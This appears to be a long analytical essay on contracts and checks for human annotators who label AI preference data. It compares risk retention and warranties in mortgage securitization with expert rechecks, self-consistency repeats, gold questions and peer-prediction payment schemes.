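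Mixed pools, in which the sponsor had made some of the loans and bought the rest from other lenders, lost 4.3%, almost as much as pools whose sponsor had made none of the loans. A stake therefore seems to have helped mainly when the company that bore the losses also did all the screening. A vendor that buys its labels from several subcontractors may be in the same position as the sponsor of a mixed pool.

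James inferred that a 5% stake would probably matter a lot, since the sponsors in the study had kept 3% or less. But that stake usually absorbed the first losses, which made it a much stronger incentive than a 5% share of all losses. The sponsors also chose which loans to put in which pools, so a lender that privately knew some of its loans were good had a reason to keep the risk on those, even if keeping it didn't make anyone more careful.

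The law itself provides a better test because it exempted only some deals involving commercial mortgages, such as loans on offices and apartment buildings. In *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, Furfine (2020) compared how the loans in covered and exempt deals changed when the rule took effect. Loans in covered deals became safer by their recorded characteristics. They also got into trouble less often than those characteristics would predict, so the lenders may have screened better for things the investors couldn't see.

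Borrowers paid for this safety through higher interest rates, which rose by about 0.47 percentage points, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan, according to the working-paper version of Furfine (2018). They could also borrow about $3.60 less for every $100 of the property's value. Sponsors evidently thought the rule was expensive, since lenders hurried loans into deals in the months before it began. The evidence on loan quality is weak mainly because the rule had covered commercial mortgages for less than two years when this version came out, which left little time for loans to go bad.

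*Risk Retention Rules* (2024) reached similar conclusions about commercial mortgages. After the rule took effect, loans were less likely to default, and sponsors took longer to securitize them and were less likely to shop around for a favorable credit rating. Banks' lending also grew more slowly. Together, these studies suggest that retention makes producers more careful but has an economic cost. A vendor that accepted part of the risk of bad labels would presumably charge more for them.

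A stake no longer gives its owner a reason to be careful once the owner has quietly sold it. In *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?*, Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani (2019) found that some buyers of the first-loss slices of commercial mortgage deals sold them into other complex securities before the financial crisis. The remaining investors couldn't see these sales, and the supposedly safer slices of the original deals were then more likely to default.

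Keeping a stake also doesn't correct a producer's honest mistakes. Furfine cites an argument by the economist Paul Willen that financial firms already had too much of their own money in property before the crisis, so forcing them to keep more would have made matters worse. Similarly, a vendor that believes its annotators are careful may not check them more closely, even if it has promised a refund.

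One argument against giving every producer the same stake comes from a model that Furfine summarizes. In it, a mandatory 5% stake makes it harder for investors to tell good loans from bad, because sponsors must keep it whether their loans are good or bad. In *Skin-in-the-Game in ABS Transactions*, Krahnen and Wilde (2021) compare the American and European rules and propose replacing the mandatory minimum with a requirement that sponsors disclose how much risk they really keep. In the market for labels, a developer could learn something about a vendor from whether it offers a voluntary warranty, since promising refunds for bad labels costs a vendor less if it expects to deliver few of them.

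### Stakes bought with other people's money

The rule fitted some firms badly. A collateralized loan obligation, or CLO, is a fund that buys loans to companies and sells investors claims on them. The manager who picks the loans earns fees for this service and often has little capital. When regulators proposed to apply the rule to CLO managers, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2014) objected on these grounds.

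The managers' trade association sued and won. An appeals court held that managers of open-market CLOs, which buy their loans from others, aren't "securitizers" under the law and needn't keep any risk (Justia, *The Loan Syndications and Trading Assoc. v. SEC*, 2018). The ruling affected a market of roughly $500 billion (Congressional Research Service, *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling*, 2018).

Regulators had also written an alternative for these funds that let the bank that arranged a loan keep the risk. Oliver Wyman had thought this infeasible. Orrick's *OCC proposes amendments to public welfare investment, credit risk retention, and nondiscrimination* (2026) reports that one of the six agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), proposed changes to its retention rules in April 2026. The OCC's notice would remove the alternative for these funds.

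Managers who did have to keep a stake often found someone else to pay for it. Creditflux's *In Europe, captive CLO equity funds are a boon to CLO managers* describes partnerships in which outside investors gave European managers the capital for the required 5%. American managers had raised similar funds before the court ruling, and *CLO managers tap captive capital for ‘uneconomical’ deals* reports that these funds came to back 80% of new deals. Managers who meet the requirement this way may lose little of their own money if the loans they choose go bad.

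There are two better ways to deal with a producer who has no capital. One is to put the producer's fee at risk. Milbank's *US Risk Retention Rules* argued that CLO managers already had enough at stake because they receive most of their fees only after investors have received their interest, so the fees arrive late or not at all if the fund does badly. The other is to find an outsider who will take the first losses, and let them inspect what they are buying. The rule for commercial mortgages allows up to two outside investors to buy the first-loss slice, but they must examine every loan and generally have to hold the slice for at least five years. Furfine notes that before the crisis, a sponsor that couldn't find such a buyer usually couldn't complete the deal.

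### Promises to take bad loans back

A warranty is more selective than a 5% stake about which losses the producer bears. Lenders that sold mortgages usually promised that they had described the loans correctly, for example that the borrower would live in the house, and agreed to buy back any they had misdescribed. Bubb and Kaufman mention that some contracts also made the lender take back loans that defaulted soon after the sale. In theory, warranties divide the risk well, because the lender pays for its own false statements while investors bear the risk that house prices will fall, which the lender can't control.

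In practice, false statements were common. Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, checked what sellers had told investors against credit records. They found false information about the borrower's equity in the home in 7% to 14% of loans, often because the seller hadn't disclosed a second mortgage. These loans defaulted about 70% more often than similar loans, yet investors hadn't paid any less for the pools that contained them. In *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (2016), John Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana also looked for inflated valuations and found at least one sign of misreporting in nearly half of the loans they examined.

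Warranties failed to prevent this because a buyer has to discover a breach, prove it and collect the money. Investors owned slices of pools containing thousands of loans and didn't have the borrowers' files. While house prices rose, even borrowers with misdescribed loans could usually sell or refinance, so few people looked for breaches. By the time defaults gave investors a reason to look, some of the lenders that had given the warranties were bankrupt, including New Century, which went bankrupt in 2007.

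A developer could more easily enforce a warranty on labels, because it has the whole record and can ask an expert to judge the same two answers again. But it would have just as much trouble collecting from a bankrupt vendor.

### The same devices in a labeling contract

Each of these devices has a rough equivalent for labels.

| Term in a labeling contract | Who bears the loss | Closest equivalent in lending | Evidence of use |
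|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for agreeing with an expert or an answer key | Annotator | Manager's incentive fee | Used in experiments; few details of commercial schemes |
| No pay for rejected or unfinished work | Annotator | Manager's unpaid fee | Workers at several vendors describe it |
| Free rework of a rejected batch | Vendor | Buying back loans that default early | A familiar term in outsourcing; few public details for labels |
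| Part of the price held back until a later check | Vendor | 5% retention | Mainly a proposal |
| Refund for faults found after acceptance | Vendor | Warranty | Mainly a proposal |

Developers and vendors rarely publish their contracts, so some of the proposals may already be in use. Even specialists' accounts of annotators' bonuses differ. *How Humans Help LLMs* says that a base salary plus a bonus for passing a quality test is widely adopted. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which shares some authors with it, says that the current system relies on an "honor code" or on cumbersome checks by experts. Neither paper cites a vendor's contract.

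Of the ways to make annotators bear some of the risk, leaving work unpaid has the clearest evidence and is also the crudest. Outlier's rule on expired tasks, for example, made annotators bear a loss for slowness rather than carelessness.

### What it costs to buy care with a bonus

Suppose taking care over a label costs an annotator

kη²/2

where η is her commitment level and k is $0.40. Full care then costs her 20 cents a label, in time and effort, and half as much care costs her 5 cents. The developer has an expert judge the same comparison and pays her only if they agree. The probability of agreement is

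(1 + 0.3η)/2

so she agrees with the expert 50% of the time if she guesses and 65% of the time if she is fully careful. The gap is small because these are close calls. Two careful people would agree 65% of the time if each of them chose the more popular answer about 77% of the time.

Suppose also that she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average pay and not about how much it varies. If the developer pays her b for each agreement, she chooses η to maximize

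b(1 + 0.3η)/2 − 0.20η²

Raising η slightly adds 0.15b to her pay and 0.40η to her costs, per unit of η. She will choose full care (η = 1) only if the added pay at that level is at least as large as the added cost, so b must be at least 0.40/0.15, or $2.67.

| Per label | Guessing | Full care |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreeing with the expert | 50% | 65% |
| Average pay | $1.33 | $1.73 |
| Cost of care | $0.00 | $0.20 |
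| Average gain to the annotator | $1.33 | $1.53 |

The bonus gives the annotator a reason to be careful, since she gains 20 cents a label by doing so. But the developer pays $1.73 on average for 20 cents' worth of care, and an annotator who clicks at random still earns $1.33.

In theory, the developer can get that money back by charging the annotator to take part. *How Humans Help LLMs* includes this solution for risk-neutral annotators, as a fixed payment that can be negative. The annotator would pay $1.53 for each label she judged and receive $2.67 whenever she agreed with the expert. On average, an annotator who took full care would earn a net 20 cents a label from the developer, just enough to cover her effort, and a guesser would lose 20 cents a label.

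Nobody would take a job that made them pay for bad work, and many annotators couldn't afford to. Limited liability therefore forces the developer to reward good work generously instead of punishing bad work. The developer may then choose not to pay for careful work at all. Suppose a careful label is worth $1.20 more to the developer than a guess. Using the bonus to get a commitment level of η costs the developer 1.33η + 0.40η² on average, which is more than the 1.20η it gains for any η above zero. So the developer settles for guesses, even though a careful label would take the annotator only 20 cents' worth of effort.

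This makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because it assumes that the annotator's time has no other use. If she could earn $1 elsewhere in the time each label takes, the developer would have to pay $1.20 for a careful label even if it could watch her work. The bonus then adds only 53 cents to the developer's cost. If she could earn $1.53 elsewhere, the bonus adds nothing, because the developer can put her ordinary pay at risk instead of paying her more. Well-paid annotators are therefore easier to motivate with money at risk, just as they are easier to deter with the threat of removal.

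If the developer checks only one label in ten, the bonus rises to $26.67 per agreement. The averages stay the same, but the annotator's pay becomes more uncertain, which real people dislike.

### Steady bonuses, all-or-nothing bonuses and Shah and Zhou's rule

Most of the results in *How Humans Help LLMs* concern annotators who dislike uncertainty. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of contract. Under a linear contract, each successful check adds the same amount to the annotator's pay. Under a binary contract, she gets a fixed bonus if she passes the test as a whole, for example by agreeing with the expert on at least 60 of 100 comparisons.

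They measure how far each contract falls short of the ideal, in which the developer can see η directly. If the developer makes n checks, and I is the amount of information about η in each one (technically, the Fisher information), the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

1/(I × n) for the best linear contract, and 1/√(I × n × log n) for the best binary one.

Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under a linear contract, but only to a little under half under a binary one. Liu and colleagues also proved that no contract can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

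The reason is that an all-or-nothing bonus rewards extra care only near the pass mark. An annotator who is sure to pass or sure to fail gains nothing from one more careful label. In the example above, a fully careful annotator would still miss the pass mark of 60 about one time in eight and lose the whole bonus. With half the usual care, she would pass about a third of the time. Under a linear contract, an annotator who scores 59 instead of 60 loses one small payment.

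Earlier theory had favored the all-or-nothing bonus. Frick and colleagues (2023) found that it performs extremely well when a worker can choose only from a fixed list of effort levels, such as "careful" and "careless", because a modest number of checks can tell those apart. An annotator who can slack off by 1% is much harder to catch. The newer result covers what happens as the number of checks grows, so it doesn't establish which contract is cheaper with only ten checks. It is still a good reason to be suspicious of a vendor that gives large bonuses for clearing a single quality threshold.

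In *Double or Nothing* (2016), Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou proposed a payment rule to reduce what random clickers earn. Workers may skip questions, and a few of the questions are gold questions, whose answers the buyer already knows. Workers can't tell which ones these are. Each worker starts with a fixed sum. Every correct answer to a gold question multiplies the sum by 1/T, where T is the confidence level above which the buyer wants workers to answer. Skipping a gold question leaves the sum unchanged, and a single wrong answer to one reduces it to zero. If a worker has probability p of being right on a gold question, answering multiplies her expected pay by p/T, while skipping leaves it unchanged, so she does best to answer only when p is greater than T.

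With T = 80%, five gold questions and a starting sum of $1, a worker who gets all five right earns $3.05. A worker who guesses at random on two-option questions earns about 10 cents on average, but would get $1 by skipping them all. Shah and Zhou proved that no other rule both rewards honest skipping and satisfies a mild condition they call "no free lunch", which roughly means that someone who gets every answered gold question wrong receives the minimum payment. In preliminary experiments, the rule lowered error rates at the same or lower cost.

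The rule suits factual questions, such as whether an answer misstates a drug dose, but it doesn't work when annotators must choose between answers of similar quality. A careful annotator who agrees with an expert 65% of the time on such choices would keep her pay after five of them only 12% of the time, so it would be sensible for her to skip them all. Even on factual questions, a single gold question with a wrong reference answer would wipe out the pay of everyone who answered it correctly.

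### The risk to annotators

All these bonuses make an annotator's income depend partly on luck. Suppose she labels 1,000 comparisons in a week, and the developer checks 100 of them, paying $26.67 per agreement. A fully careful annotator would earn $1,733 on average, but one week in 20 she would earn less than about $1,525. Someone with savings could cover the shortfall, but for a typical worker in the survey by TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, even a smaller one could mean missing the rent. An annotator would be right to demand higher pay in return, which makes the bonus more expensive for the developer. Delaying the payment until the developer has trained a model doesn't help much, since the loan officers in India responded to high-stakes bonuses only when they were paid quickly.

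The developer may also reject good work. In the example, a fully careful annotator disagrees with the expert 35% of the time, and each disagreement on a fully checked batch saves the developer $2.67. This creates a moral hazard for the developer, which can keep the labels and save money by calling them wrong. The annotator usually can't tell whether the expert honestly disagreed with her. A developer could remove this temptation by setting aside a fixed sum for bonuses and giving whatever one annotator fails to earn to the others, or by letting someone independent settle disputes. However, the first solution would let annotators profit from one another's failures.

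On questions of taste, a bonus for agreement can reward carelessness. Suppose a careful annotator prefers the short answer about the necklaces 70% of the time, while the expert prefers the long one 70% of the time. If she gives her honest opinion, they agree on only 42% of such comparisons. She would earn more by flipping a coin, which yields 50% agreement, and still more by marking the long answer every time, which yields 70%. This is fine if the developer is using annotators as a cheaper source of the expert's opinion, but it defeats the purpose if the developer wants to know what ordinary people prefer.

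### Putting the risk on the vendor

A vendor can usually bear risk better than an annotator can. It has more money, and good and bad luck largely cancel out across thousands of annotators. Unlike an annotator, it can also change the time limits and training that cause many bad labels.

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 medical comparisons for $100,000, pays $90,000 on delivery and holds back $10,000 for six months. Experts then recheck 500 labels chosen at random. Careful annotators would agree with the experts 90% of the time, so the vendor loses $500 for each percentage point below 90, up to the full $10,000. If the annotators guessed on half the comparisons, agreement would be about 70% and the vendor would lose all $10,000, more than the $6,000 it saved by skipping its own quality checks.

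A vendor that did nothing wrong would still lose about $270 on average, which it can add to its price, because it loses money on an unlucky sample but gains nothing from a lucky one. An annotator who supplied 1,000 of the labels would have only about five in the sample, and even if she was careful, the experts would disagree with at least one of them about 41% of the time. The check is therefore a reasonable test of a vendor, but an annotator's result would depend mostly on chance.

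Unlike a share in the model's success, the holdback ties the vendor's loss to its own labels, so the developer doesn't have to trace a fault through training. It also protects the developer better than a warranty if the vendor goes out of business, as Sama is doing, because the developer already has the money. But the vendor can lose only $10,000 of it, which wouldn't deter a vendor that could save $15,000 by neglecting its checks, though the prospect of losing the next contract might.

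The vendor might also pass the loss down by docking annotators' pay whenever the developer keeps part of the holdback. The people with the least money and the least control would then bear the risk. A developer could forbid this in the contract, as American regulators forbid sponsors to hedge, but it would have to check that the vendor obeyed. The vendor could dock pay without the developer seeing, much as some commercial mortgage investors disposed of their stakes where other investors couldn't see.

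For ordinary labels, the most promising arrangement is to pay annotators properly for their time, give them at most a modest linear bonus on questions with clear answers, and make the vendor bear a larger loss if a later check finds poor labels. The case for this arrangement is weaker for safety labels, because the developer sets the contract terms and has little reason to withhold payment over harm that costs it nothing.

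## Measuring how carefully an annotator works

Bonuses, holdbacks and the threat of removal all require measuring how careful the annotators were. Nobody can see an annotator's commitment level, η, so the developer has to infer it by comparing her labels with an expert's labels, other annotators' labels, her own earlier labels or known answers.

Chance makes all these comparisons less reliable. Someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time, and a careful annotator sometimes disagrees with a sensible expert. The developer therefore needs enough checks to tell carelessness from bad luck, which can mean a very large number for preference labels.

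### Having an expert redo the labels

The developer picks some of the annotator's comparisons at random and has an expert judge the same pairs. It counts how often the two agree, and passes the annotator if the rate is high enough. *How Humans Help LLMs* gives the probability of agreement on any one comparison as

(1 + c̄η)/2

where c̄ measures how clearly and how similarly the two people prefer one answer. For a single comparison, let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers B, and pₑ the probability that the expert does. Then

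c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

and c̄ is the average of c over all the comparisons. On the ibuprofen question, if careful annotators choose B 90% of the time and pharmacists choose it 95% of the time, c is 0.72. If either of them is indifferent, c is zero and the comparison reveals nothing about care. If they lean opposite ways, as in the necklace example, c is negative.

On close calls like those in the bonus example, c̄ is 0.3. A fully careful annotator agrees with the expert on 65% of them, and one who guesses on a fifth (η = 0.8) agrees on 62%. The developer wants no more than a 5% chance of failing the careful annotator and a 5% chance of passing the other. The number of checks it needs is roughly

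n = [1.645 × (√(a₁(1 − a₁)) + √(a₀(1 − a₀))) / (a₁ − a₀)]²

where a₁ and a₀ are the two agreement rates, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5% of a bell curve at one end. This comes to about 2,800 checks, with a pass mark of about 63.5%. At $10 for each expert judgment, the developer would spend $28,000 to assess one person. If she labels 1,000 comparisons a week, it would take her almost three weeks just to produce enough labels to check.

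The developer needs fewer checks to detect guessing when an annotator guesses more often or when the questions are clearer. An annotator who guesses on half of the same comparisons would agree with the expert 57.5% of the time, and the developer could distinguish her from a careful annotator with about 450 checks. If every comparison were as clear as the ibuprofen question, the developer could detect guessing on a fifth of them with about 300 checks.

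Liu and colleagues estimated how many samples it would take to bring the two kinds of error down to a reasonable level on four preference datasets. The answer was 100 to 500 for three of them and far fewer for the fourth, where one answer is usually clearly better. These figures are an optimistic bound, because they describe the best possible test, designed with perfect knowledge of how people's preferences divide on every pair. Real developers don't have that knowledge. The researchers didn't either, so they estimated the divisions from reward models or from ratings, some of which GPT-4 had produced.

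Individual checks look impractical even with the optimistic figures. If the developer has to recheck a few hundred of each annotator's 1,000 weekly labels, it could simply hire the experts to do the labeling, as Liu and colleagues point out, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

The developer also has to know c̄, because the agreement rate gives only the product c̄η. An annotator who agrees with the expert 62% of the time might be guessing on a fifth of the comparisons if c̄ is 0.3, or judging every one carefully if c̄ is 0.24. The developer could estimate c̄ by having people it trusts label the same pairs, but that adds to the cost.

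Even with a 5% error rate, many of the annotators who fail the test may be careful, which matters a lot if failing means losing the job. If 100 of 1,000 annotators guess on a fifth of their comparisons, the test will catch about 95 of them. It will also fail about 45 of the 900 careful ones, so almost a third of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong.

### Comparing annotators with one another

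A cheaper method is to give the same comparisons to several annotators and see how often they agree. The same reasoning gives the probability that two of them agree as

(1 + kη₁η₂)/2

where η₁ and η₂ are their commitment levels and k is the average of 4(p − ½)². On the ibuprofen question k is 0.64, so two fully careful annotators agree 82% of the time.

But η₁ and η₂ are interchangeable in this formula. If a careful annotator works with a colleague who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons, both will have the same agreement rate, about 76%. A vendor that drops people for low agreement could therefore drop the one careful person on a careless team.

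Adding a third annotator helps show who is more careful. Suppose Ana agrees with Ben 76% of the time and with Chloe 76% of the time, but Ben and Chloe agree with each other only 70% of the time. Ana is then probably the most careful of the three. Solving the formula for commitment level gives her a value about 1.3 times theirs. We still can't tell how careful any of them is in absolute terms, because k is usually unknown.

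The calculation also relies on careless people guessing independently. If Ben and Chloe both mark the longer answer whenever they are in a hurry, they will agree with each other more than with Ana, and she will look like the careless one.

### Giving her the same comparison twice

Liu and colleagues prefer a self-consistency check, which uses the annotator as her own expert. The developer picks some of her comparisons at random, puts them back in her queue and counts how often her second label matches the first. The probability of a match is

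1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how inconsistent a careful person is. If δ is 0, she always gives the same answer when she is careful. If δ is 0.1, she contradicts herself on 5% of the comparisons she judges carefully.

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches her own earlier label 95% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 does so 86% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, the developer needs about 107 repeats, with a pass mark of about 98 matches. At $1 a label, the repeats cost about $107, compared with $28,000 for the expert checks.

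| Check | Agreement if fully careful | Agreement if guessing on a fifth | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close calls (c̄ = 0.3) | 65% | 62% | About 2,800 |
| Expert, clear questions (c̄ = 0.72) | 86% | 79% | About 300 |
| Repeats, consistent person (δ = 0.1) | 95% | 86% | About 107 |
| Repeats, inconsistent person (δ = 0.5) | 75% | 70% | About 860 |

Asking an annotator the same question twice is a better check of her care than comparing her answer with an expert's when the question divides people. Such a question may still be easy for each person. Half of all people might prefer the gold necklace and half the silver one, and all of them might be sure. A careful annotator might therefore disagree with the expert, but she should still agree with her own earlier answer.

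The developer needs enough checks to set pay as well as to spot careless annotators. After 100 expert checks at c̄ = 0.3, the developer's estimate of a careful annotator's η would typically be off by about 0.32, which is far too much error to base a bonus on. After 100 repeats at δ = 0.1, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.05.

Liu and colleagues also simulated the method, with 10,000 trials for each setting. Over a wide range of sample sizes, the repeats led to fewer errors than even the best possible expert check. The advantage was greatest on the dataset with the most close calls. But the researchers chose the values of δ instead of measuring them in real annotators, and the result depends heavily on δ being small.

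Their formula may also overstate how hard carelessness is to detect. It assumes that an annotator who was careful with a comparison the first time is careful the second time too. If an annotator with η = 0.8 instead decides afresh each time, she is careful both times for only 64% of the repeats. Her match rate is then about 79% instead of 86%, and fewer repeats would be needed to detect her carelessness.

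### Careless but consistent, careful but inconsistent

Showing an annotator the same two answers twice exposes random guessing but not a fixed habit. If the developer swaps the answers' positions the second time, an annotator who always picks the one on the left will contradict herself on every repeat. Swapping doesn't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because she will choose the same one both times.

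An annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better can also be perfectly consistent if the chatbot is. She may look better than her honest colleagues. A careful person with δ = 0.1 would match on all 107 repeats only about once in 240 attempts, so a perfect score is a little suspicious. It isn't proof, because some people have steadier opinions and some will remember the pair. A guesser who remembers the pair can also repeat her guess.

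Misunderstanding the instructions has the same effect as a habit. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. She can be diligent, honest and consistent, and still judge responses by a different standard from the one the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for differences between groups of annotators, or asking annotators how they understand the criteria.

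Honest people can also fail a consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues, a person's earlier answers had little relation to their later ones, and many of them probably had no settled opinion. If safety judgments are like this, δ could be much larger than 0.1. At δ = 0.5, the developer would need about 860 repeats.

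Worse, a developer that relies on the match rate without knowing δ can mistake uncertainty for laziness. A fully careful annotator with δ = 0.28 matches herself 86% of the time, the same rate as someone with δ = 0.1 who guesses on a fifth of her comparisons.

Dropping inconsistent annotators can substantially change a developer's safety data. In two feedback datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people from any small group would change some verdicts, so the 18.6% isn't all due to inconsistency. Still, these annotators' labels leaned in a particular direction instead of canceling out. A developer that drops them can't be sure whether it has removed careless labels or the honest opinions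 of people who found the questions hard.

So a low match rate is a good reason to look more closely at someone's work, and a poor reason to dismiss her automatically.

### Gold questions

A vendor can check how carefully annotators work by giving them gold questions, whose answers it already knows. It needs relatively few, because careful people rarely miss them. Suppose a careful annotator gets 99% of them right, and one who guesses on a fifth of them gets about 89% right. If the vendor gives each annotator 60 gold questions and allows two mistakes, about 2% of careful annotators will fail and about 4% of those who guess will pass. The vendor can also reuse the questions, so it pays an expert for each answer only once.

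Good gold questions for preference labels are hard to find because many comparisons are matters of opinion. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that these questions should have near-certain answers and look like the other questions annotators see. The researchers used a reward model to find them, keeping the pairs for which its estimated probability that people prefer one answer was furthest from 50%. They suggest that human experts then review the selection.

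That last step is important. The researchers tried the method on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the tenth of the data about which it was most certain. This is good for an automatic method, but a vendor that might dock people's pay over a wrong answer key would want a rate much closer to 100%.

In an experiment on Prolific, each of the 90 participants saw nine prompts, many of which asked for help with something harmful, and chose the safer of two responses to each. Two of the nine were gold questions. For 45 participants, these looked like all the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included a sentence that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to select. Participants earned a bonus worth half the base pay for getting the gold questions right.

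The researchers used accuracy on the other seven questions to measure how good each person's work was.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of people who passed | Accuracy of people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed did better work than people who failed in both groups, and the gap was larger with the disguised questions. But one question out of seven is worth about 14 points, so the two gaps differ by less than a third of a question per person, which is weak evidence with 90 people.

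The instructions may also have confused some careful participants. In the version printed in the paper, one prompt asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. One response advises against it and the other explains how, and the added sentence tells participants to select the second. Anyone who stuck to the main task and chose the safer response failed the check. If several careful people did this, the gap for the instructed questions would have narrowed even if such questions are no worse at detecting carelessness.

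A bigger limitation is that the seven ordinary questions were easy too. The researchers chose only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%. So the experiment suggests that people who do well on clear questions do well on other clear questions, but it provides little evidence about how they would do on the ibuprofen question, which takes six minutes to answer with a drug reference. An annotator who reads short items properly and guesses on the long medical ones could pass every gold question of this kind.

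A chatbot would probably pass them too, since the researchers picked questions that an AI model finds easy. To catch annotators who use chatbots or rely on habits, a developer needs some gold questions that experts have worked through and on which the usual shortcuts fail. For example, if the shorter answer is right in half of them, an annotator who always picks the longer one will get half wrong. Such questions cost more to make, but they test the work the developer is most worried about.

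Annotators can also learn which questions are gold. Suppose a vendor gives the same 60 gold questions to all 1,000 annotators but sends each ordinary comparison to only three people. Annotators who compare notes in a group chat will soon notice which items everyone has seen. They can then be careful on those and guess on the rest. The gold-question paper cites earlier research on this sort of collusion and recommends using from a few tens to a hundred gold questions, because a small set is easier to attack. Replacing them regularly would also help, and the paper mentions a 2011 proposal to produce new ones automatically by altering items people have already labeled, with a person checking what kinds of alteration to make.

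*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a check that doesn't need an answer key. The annotators are chatbot users whom nobody has vetted or hired, and they choose between two answers. The developer generates one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. It doesn't know which answer is better in any particular case, but a user who is paying attention should choose the stronger model's answer more often. The developer can then give less weight to users who don't.

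Every comparison becomes a weak gold question this way, so there are no separate gold questions for annotators to spot. But if careful annotators choose the stronger model's answer 75% of the time, someone who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons will choose it 70% of the time, and it takes about 860 comparisons to tell them apart. Someone who always chooses the longer answer would also pass if the stronger model tends to write more.

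### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays an annotator according to how well her reports match or predict other people's. It appeals to economists and computer scientists because it needs no expert or answer key. The simplest version pays two annotators whenever they give the same label, but both can then earn the maximum by always marking the first answer.

A better version subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe one such mechanism, which Shnayder and colleagues developed from the scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh for questions with a true answer. It works as follows for two annotators, Ana and Ben:

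1. Ana and Ben both judge one comparison, and each also judges others that the other person doesn't see.
2. Ana gets 1 point if they agree on the shared comparison and 0 if they don't.
3. The developer works out how often each of them marks the first answer, and how often the second, on the comparisons they didn't share.
4. From these frequencies, it calculates how often they would agree if their labels were unrelated, and subtracts that from Ana's score.

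Suppose every comparison is as clear as the ibuprofen question, and the developer shuffles the answers so that neither the better nor the longer one tends to come first.

| What both annotators do | How often they agree | Agreement expected by chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always mark the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
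| Always mark the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

With the subtraction, annotators earn nothing for always marking the first answer, and careful work earns more than choosing at random. But marking the longer answer earns the most and takes almost no effort.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider mechanisms that work for any group of three or more people, don't require the designer to know in advance how people's judgments are distributed, and rely only on the participants' own reports. For any such mechanism, there are situations in which everyone does better by coordinating on something irrelevant but easy to judge, such as length, than by working honestly. The mechanism rewards agreement, and the designer can't tell from the reports alone whether people agree about quality or about length.

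Gao and colleagues cite some experiments with real people in which participants reported truthfully, and another in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Annotators could coordinate without planning to, for example if everyone in a hurry already prefers the longer answer.

One fix is for the developer to have an expert redo a random fraction of the comparisons, pay annotators for agreeing with the expert on those, and use peer prediction for the rest. Alternatively, the developer could pay a flat amount for everything the expert doesn't check. Gao and colleagues proved that, under conditions they consider natural, the flat-pay arrangement needs no more expert checks than one using any of the suitable peer-prediction mechanisms they knew of, even though peer prediction uses extra information.

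For example, suppose a careful judgment takes 20 cents' worth of effort, and an annotator earns $5 for matching the expert on a checked comparison. If the longer answer is better half the time, an annotator who always picks it matches the expert 50% of the time, while a careful annotator matches 86% of the time. Care therefore raises average earnings by $1.80 per checked comparison. If the rest earn flat pay, being careful is worthwhile once the developer checks more than one comparison in nine (0.20/1.80), whatever the other annotators do.

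Now suppose unchecked comparisons pay $1 times the peer-prediction score. If everyone picks the longer answer, each annotator earns 50 cents on an unchecked comparison. If everyone is careful, each earns 32 cents and also has to put in the effort. The developer has to check about 19% of comparisons before annotators are better off all being careful than all picking the longer answer. If they have all already settled on the longer answer, the developer has to check about 30% before one annotator would be better off switching to careful work. Peer prediction gives annotators a reason to do what the others do, and the expert checks have to outweigh it.

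Flat pay with spot checks has also worked in practice. Gao and colleagues report that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class where students graded one another's work and teaching assistants rechecked some of it.

Their result applies to annotation, with two reservations. They count only the number of expert checks and treat the rewards as free, which suits grades or points better than dollars. They also assume that the expert's judgments are noisy but unbiased, which is reasonable when the expert is checking drug advice or whether a reply breaks a written rule, but not when judging questions of taste.

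Peer prediction might still be useful for such questions if someone can stop annotators from profiting from a shared shortcut. One of the three conditions Manyika and colleagues set for their peer-agreement scheme, "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", seems aimed at this problem. But they have yet to prove that the scheme meets this condition, and Gao and colleagues' proof suggests that meeting it will be difficult without outside knowledge of what careful people would say.

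## Auditing vendors and the auditors themselves

A developer can't rely on a vendor's own quality report, because the vendor decides what goes into it. Suppose a vendor's annotators agree with experts 85% of the time. If the vendor runs five checks of 100 labels each and reports only the best one, the reported figure will average about 89% without anyone falsifying anything. The vendor can also have its reviewers correct only the items it expects the developer to check.

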